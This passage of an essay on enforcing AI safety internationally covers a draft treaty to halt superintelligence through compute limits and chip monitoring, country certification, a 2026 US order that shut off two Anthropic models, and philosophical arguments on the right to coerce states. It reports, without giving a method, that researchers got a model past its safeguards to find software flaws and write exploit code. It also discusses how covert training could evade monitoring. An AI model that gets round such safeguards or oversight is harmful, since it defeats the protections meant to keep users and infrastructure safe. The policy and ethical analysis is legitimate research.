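Like Responsible Care, the accord followed an embarrassing accident, the attack on Hugging Face, and came while the companies faced official investigations and calls for a slowdown. Unlike Responsible Care, it has had outside auditors from the start. With only six signatories, everyone will notice if one fails to hire an auditor. But no equivalent of INPO compares the companies' audit results, and no regulator can close a laboratory when an audit goes badly. The companies also compete far more fiercely than the utilities did.

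The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is a first-order duty. Its only hints of a second-order duty are the signatories' promise to meet and establish common standards and a remark that it may eventually make sense to put the four steps into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) mostly welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. He could turn out to be right if the companies use their meetings to agree on what an auditor must examine. If they don't, the history of Responsible Care suggests that the least careful signatory will benefit most from the accord's reputation.

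### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for enforcing limits on AI between states comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the text of a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

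Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, any state could join, but the United States and China would govern as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten some limits alone, but only for thirty days. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly, and they think other countries would follow the United States and China.

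The limits depend on how many calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes to train a model:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much.

Training on this scale needs specialised chips, so the treaty's inspectors would monitor them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at their full rated speed would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes a forbidden training run on them impractical. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a developer could still secretly do some training that requires approval.

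Better methods would also make the limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years to prevent models of the same ability. This is why the treaty would also restrict research.

Research is much harder to monitor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models came from experiments using less computing power than eight H100s provide, too little for inspectors to detect reliably. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and full-time auditors inside AI companies. If such research became a crime, Scher guesses that worldwide effort would fall to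 between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even that much research could matter if it included one capable secret project.

The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's request. The Executive Council must approve these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratory. Protection for each country's spying partly makes up for this weakness. Even an unrestricted right to inspections may go unused. Scher notes that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand inspections at short notice.

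The treaty's sanctions fall mainly on non-members. These states could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and might face economic sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, members could take further steps to disrupt a dangerous project, which raises the question of what gives a coalition the right to coerce states that never joined. Each member government must prohibit and prevent forbidden work within its own country, but the treaty lets each government set the punishments.

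Scher and colleagues say that governments don't yet have the will to sign this agreement. They propose starting with openness and other confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions in stages. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. This would fit the first stage, though neither government has described it as a step toward a halt.

### Certifying countries

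*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that states set up an International AI Organization. The organization would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether each country regulates AI well enough. Members would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The paper suggests that both restrictions could be conditions of certification, so a country that ignored them would lose its own certificate.

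| | Draft treaty | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Halt progress toward superintelligence | Get every country to enforce minimum safety standards |
| **Who governs** | The United States and China, each with a veto | A new organization created by states |
| **What inspectors examine** | Chips, training runs and research | Each country's own regulation |
| **Penalty for outsiders** | No chips, then wider sanctions, then disruption | Loss of export markets, and possibly of chips |
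| **Military AI** | Covered | Not covered |

Aviation safety enforcement already works partly without a world authority. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments. In January 2014, the FAA downgraded India's safety rating because it had too few qualified inspectors, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. No one had to inspect every Indian aircraft or threaten the government with any penalty beyond lost business.

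Certification demands less of states than the draft treaty because each government keeps control of its own companies. It also depends on those governments being honest and competent, and the 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of other countries trusting a respected regulator too much. Since the proposal appeared, AI has become so common in ordinary work that customs officers could hardly tell which imports it had helped produce. A ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be easier to apply. But it would not affect a developer that uses its most dangerous model only internally, whereas the treaty's limits on training would.

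Like the climate club, the two plans need particular members, in this case whoever controls the chips. Certification without the United States would still pose a real threat to American companies, which could lose foreign customers, but it could not deprive them of chips designed at home. The treaty could not begin without both powers.

### What the first movers had in common

The first movers in these cases mostly expected to gain. The utilities feared for their industry, the United States had already given up CFC spray cans, and the nuclear powers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They may also have had a duty to act and cared about it, but they rarely had to act from duty alone. An AI company that wants its rivals to accept a rule would do well to find one that also protects them from something they fear.

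Most of these arrangements also came only after a disaster or a scare. The ozone treaty is the best exception. Years before anyone discovered the ozone hole, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans because of a theory that was still in dispute.

The countries that moved first also gained influence over the rules. The nuclear powers wrote a treaty that let them keep their bombs, and the United States and China would hold vetoes under the draft AI treaty. Countries that can't move first have good reason to ask for something in return, as poorer countries did when they got the ozone fund.

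A first mover can't estimate its chance of success from these cases, because people write less about failures. Suppose 100 groups try to build an enforcing system and 10 succeed. If historians describe all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures, half of the recorded attempts will have worked, five times the true rate. Large failures leave records. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting nuclear energy under an international authority, with punishments that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union refused. But a trade association that discussed inspections for a year and gave up may leave only meeting minutes.

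Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022). Apart from treaties on trade and finance, they found little sign that treaties achieved their aims. Of the design features they examined, only enforcement mechanisms seemed to make treaties more effective. Their review includes many disappointing treaties that a list of famous cases would leave out, but it covers only treaties that states concluded, so it doesn't show how often proposals become treaties.

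## Who may impose enforcement on others

On 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a government licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two AI models it had released three days earlier. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

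He gave no specific reason in the letter, though he cited a rule about technology that foreign military intelligence services might use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this to researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models, including a competitor's, could do the same.

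The government's account is different. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

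People abroad lost the models without any say. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities. When Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos back first. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, objected that Europe was "not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

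There was little chance of an independent review. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, anyone directly harmed by one of the bureau's decisions has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary. The under secretary was Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter. His decision would have been final, and the order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless he suspended it. Congress has also exempted export controls from the usual provisions on judicial review of government agencies (Justia, *Sec. 4821*, 2024). A customer with employees in Canada sued anyway, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

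### Why the right to enforce limits the duty

Nobody can have a duty to do what they have no right to do. A man who promised to pay his daughter's school fees has no duty to pay them with stolen money, even if he can't get the money any other way. Likewise, if a coalition of states has no right to impose safety rules on countries that never agreed to them, its members can't have a duty to do so, however dangerous the technology is.

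Limits on who may impose enforcement on other countries restrict only part of the duty to create it. A state can regulate its own companies, open its laboratories to foreign inspectors or propose a treaty without having any right over other countries.

A government may lack the right to do what it has the power to do, even at home. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the bureau had published three opinions in which remote use of software did not count as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Anthropic was at least an American company under American law. A coalition that wants to bind foreign states has no such law to rely on, so it needs a moral argument.

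### Locke and Nozick: a right that everyone has

Locke holds that everyone in the state of nature may enforce the law against harming others. On this view, a coalition needs no mandate to enforce it. Locke knew the doctrine would seem strange, and he defended it with the example of a prince, who may punish a foreigner for a crime committed in his country even though the foreigner never consented to its laws. Locke thinks only a right that every person has by nature could explain this.

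However, the right only allows people to enforce a law that already exists. A coalition could use it to stop a laboratory that was about to release a lethal virus, but not to decide how much computation anyone may use to train a model, because natural law sets no such limit. Everyone also has the right equally. If the United States may inspect a dangerous laboratory in China, then China, or a small state such as Barbados, may inspect one in California.

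In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick builds on Locke by imagining people without a government who hire protection agencies, one of which becomes dominant in its area. A few people still prefer to enforce their own rights. Suppose one of them decides by an unreliable method that a client of the agency stole his horse, and sets out to punish the client. In chapter 5, Nozick argues that the agency may stop the punishment because anyone may resist a procedure they consider unreliable or unfair. Others have the same right, but only the agency is strong enough to exercise it regularly.

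But the dominant protective agency owes the independents compensation. Nozick explains why in chapter 4, using the example of forbidding an epileptic to drive. The ban may be justified, but this driver might never have hurt anyone, and he loses something important to make other people safer. Those people should compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by paying the extra cost of taking taxis instead of running a car. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

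Suppose a coalition bars other states from training frontier models. If its own members keep training them, the barred states fall behind because of a ban that protects the members, and by Nozick's principle they have a strong claim to compensation. The members could compensate them by supplying tested models, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. If nobody may train such models, the barred states are no worse off than anyone else, and it is much less clear what they are owed. A government that wanted the model for designing biological weapons would, like the roulette player, have no claim to compensation.

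Nozick also allows the agency to act on its own judgement of which procedures are too risky, which is harder to accept. Other parties may judge differently, and under his theory they have no one to appeal to. If the strongest state honestly but wrongly considers a rival's laboratories unsafe, the theory gives it no reason to doubt that judgement.

### Kant: provisional coercion

Kant argues that one party's judgement cannot settle the matter, because a unilateral will has no authority over others. He thinks people hold their rights only provisionally until there is a common authority. They may defend these rights by force but must be ready to submit them to a common judge. He even allows individuals to force one another into a shared legal order.

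Kant does not extend this right to states. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he writes that states already have a lawful constitution, so others no longer have the right to force them into a wider one. He later adds an exception for what he calls an unjust enemy, a state whose publicly declared principles would make peace impossible if everyone adopted them. Other states may unite to take away its power to do harm, but they may not divide up its territory. A government that announced it would release a dangerous model no matter how many foreigners it killed might count as an unjust enemy, but one that only had looser testing rules would not.

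On a Kantian view, a coalition may therefore protect itself for now but must work toward a common authority that could replace it. Meanwhile it should publish its rules, apply them to its own members and let someone else judge disputes. Lutnick's order met none of these conditions. He sent it privately, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic objected on similar grounds. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

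### Wellman: coercion as rescue

In *Liberalism, Samaritanism, and Political Legitimacy* (1996), Christopher Heath Wellman justifies state coercion as a way to rescue people from danger, without relying on a natural right to punish or a common will. He starts from the premise that a person may take a stranger's car without permission if that is the only way to get someone who is dying to hospital. The owner has a right to the car, but the emergency outweighs it. Similarly, he argues, everybody would be in serious danger without a state, and a state can remove that danger only by coercing everyone in its territory, including those who would rather be left alone. This coercion is permissible as long as the burden on each of them is reasonable.

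This argument is powerful for a technology that could kill millions of people. No government would have a right to refuse inspection of its laboratories if that were the only way to prevent a pandemic. But each condition has to hold. Nobody may take someone else's car to drive an injured person to hospital if an ambulance is already on its way. Similarly, a coalition may not cut off a country's supply of chips if the country would accept inspectors in return for technical help, and it should check before acting.

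It is hard to tell whether the June order met Wellman's conditions. If weaker models could find the same flaws, switching off two models reduced the danger very little. If Sacks is right that the flaw was serious and that Anthropic refused to deal with it, the order may have been the quickest remedy available. But the order applied to foreigners in every country, most of whom posed no threat.

The argument also does not identify which state may do the rescuing. Any state able to reduce the danger could claim permission to do so, and the United States and China might each coerce the same small country into following different rules. A single government prevents this within a state, but no government stands above states, so would-be rescuers have to agree on common rules first, or their rescues may create new dangers.

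### Buchanan and Keohane's standards

These arguments concern the right to coerce, but leave open how outsiders could recognise an institution that deserves it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate, since many governments don't represent their people and weak states often have little choice. They also think that requiring a worldwide democracy would make every existing global institution illegitimate.

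They propose a standard between these two. A global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persistently violate the least disputed human rights or depart from its own stated aims and procedures. It should bring benefits that people could not get without it. It must also be accountable and open enough for outsiders to check whether it meets these conditions, and they must be able to challenge the terms on which it is accountable.

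Suppose the United States and China formed a coalition that enforced limits on AI everywhere by denying chips to countries that didn't comply. If the alternative were no enforcement, the coalition would probably pass the test of comparative benefit, because these two countries host most of the frontier developers. But Buchanan and Keohane also compare an institution with other feasible ones. If an organisation open to every state could provide much more safety without a long delay, the coalition would have a weaker claim to rule.

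Enforcement by two governments would do badly on accountability. If each could veto any finding against itself, as the draft treaty against superintelligence seems to allow, nobody could hold either to the rules. An independent inspectorate with the right to publish its findings would help, even if it could not punish anyone, since other governments could use those findings to decide whether to keep cooperating.

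Excluded countries could have a voice without having a veto. Barbados, for example, should be told the reasons for a rule and the evidence behind any accusation, and it should have a hearing before it loses access to chips and some way to propose changes. Campaigners and independent scientists also need access to information, because a government may keep quiet to please a powerful ally. Democracies would have to keep consenting to the arrangement. The 32 states that have backed Finland and Norway's call want frontier AI to be controlled, but they might not accept control by two governments.

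The standard doesn't strictly apply to the June order, which was a national measure, but two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked very similar questions about it. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether he had judged all models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the order. He lifted it twelve days later. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it without defining criteria for doing so.

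### Despotism, capture and frozen rules

Kant feared a world enforcer. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he warns that laws lose their force as a government spreads over more territory, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" before collapsing into anarchy. Modern technology makes this despotism more worrying, because an enforcer that monitored the world's computing could use the same powers against journalists or political opponents. If it also had the only advanced AI, it might never collapse. People can sometimes escape a tyrannical state by fleeing to another, but under a tyrannical world enforcer they would have no other state to flee to.

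An enforcer may also favor those who are already ahead, even if the governments that write the rules sincerely think they are protecting everyone. A rule that stops all new training of AI models leaves the current leaders with the best ones, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left five states with their nuclear weapons.

Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. A 1961 UN drug treaty placed cannabis in its strictest category, together with heroin. The responsible UN commission removed it from that category only in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, long after many doctors had begun prescribing it. AI changes far more quickly than medical opinion about cannabis did, so a bad rule could cause harm much sooner.

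Heavy-handed enforcement may also drive countries out of the system. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that, after the June order, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said Europe had to develop its own capable models because the United States could shut off American ones at any time. Others disagreed, including Paul Röttger at Oxford, who thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. If Rieck's view prevails, an order meant to keep dangerous models away from foreigners will have encouraged more of them to build their own.

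### Safeguards and what they cost

One way to limit an enforcer is to divide its powers, so that different bodies write the rules, inspect, judge and punish. This makes abuse harder, but also justified action. Suppose three independent bodies vote on each emergency order, and each judges one order in five wrongly.

| | Abusive orders that pass | Justified orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| **One body decides** | 20% | 80% |
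| **All three must agree** | 0.8% | 51.2% |
| **Two of three must agree** | 10.4% | 89.6% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree prevents more abuse and blocks fewer justified orders than relying on one body. Requiring all three nearly eliminates abuse but blocks almost half of the justified orders. A sensible design might therefore let two bodies impose a short suspension but require all three for a permanent ban. These figures depend on the bodies making mistakes independently, which they would not do if the same two governments appointed all their members.

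Expiry dates keep rules from staying in force by default. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", so it would have continued if he had done nothing. If an order lapses after 30 days, someone has to defend it again to keep it in force. Renewal can become routine, though. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Requiring a different body to approve each renewal and publish its reasons would help. Expiry is also dangerous if a single member can block a renewal that everyone else considers necessary, so the basic duty to accept inspections should probably not expire.

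Limiting penalties to the withdrawal of benefits makes despotism less likely, because a coalition that can only refuse to trade has no army to misuse. It also raises fewer questions about rights, since nobody has to sell advanced chips to a country that won't say how it will use them. But withdrawal can badly hurt those who depend on the benefit, as it hurt the companies that had built products on Fable. A coalition should give warning where it safely can, exempt goods such as medical equipment, and end the penalty once the country complies.

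Buchanan and Keohane suggest another safeguard in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), an article about war. States that want to use force against a future threat would have to present their evidence first and submit to an impartial review afterwards, with penalties if their case proved false. A coalition that cut off a country's chip supply could accept similar terms. If inspectors later found no dangerous project, the coalition would have to compensate the country, which would also meet Nozick's requirement.

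### When the objections defeat the duty

Most of these objections concern the design of an enforcer, so they change what a coalition should build but don't remove its duty to build something. If secrecy is the problem, the coalition should publish its reasons. If the rules favour incumbents, the coalition should apply them to incumbents first and share the benefits. A government that refuses to discuss any enforcement because one proposal lacked an appeals process is using the objection as an excuse.

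An objection defeats the duty to build a particular enforcer when no available safeguard would make that enforcer permissible. This could happen because the enforcer would create more risk than it removes. Suppose a world enforcer would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 4% but bring a 7% chance of permanent tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The risks would then add up to 11%, so people would be safer without the enforcer. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why justifying a very powerful enforcer takes evidence of a very serious danger, while justifying a system that only inspects and reports takes much less.

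The duty also does not apply where milder means would work almost as well as coercion, or where the danger is too small to justify overriding anyone's refusal. For example, a coalition may not cut off a country's chip supply to prevent more break-ins like the one at the Medicare portal.

Military force is the hardest case. The draft treaty would let its members disrupt a dangerous project in a state that never joined, once other measures had failed. If the project threatened everyone's life and the members could stop it without killing many people, this would probably be permissible under Wellman's argument, and perhaps under Kant's exception. But bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the attack was meant to prevent, so the members would have no right to attack, and therefore no duty to, unless waiting was clearly more dangerous.
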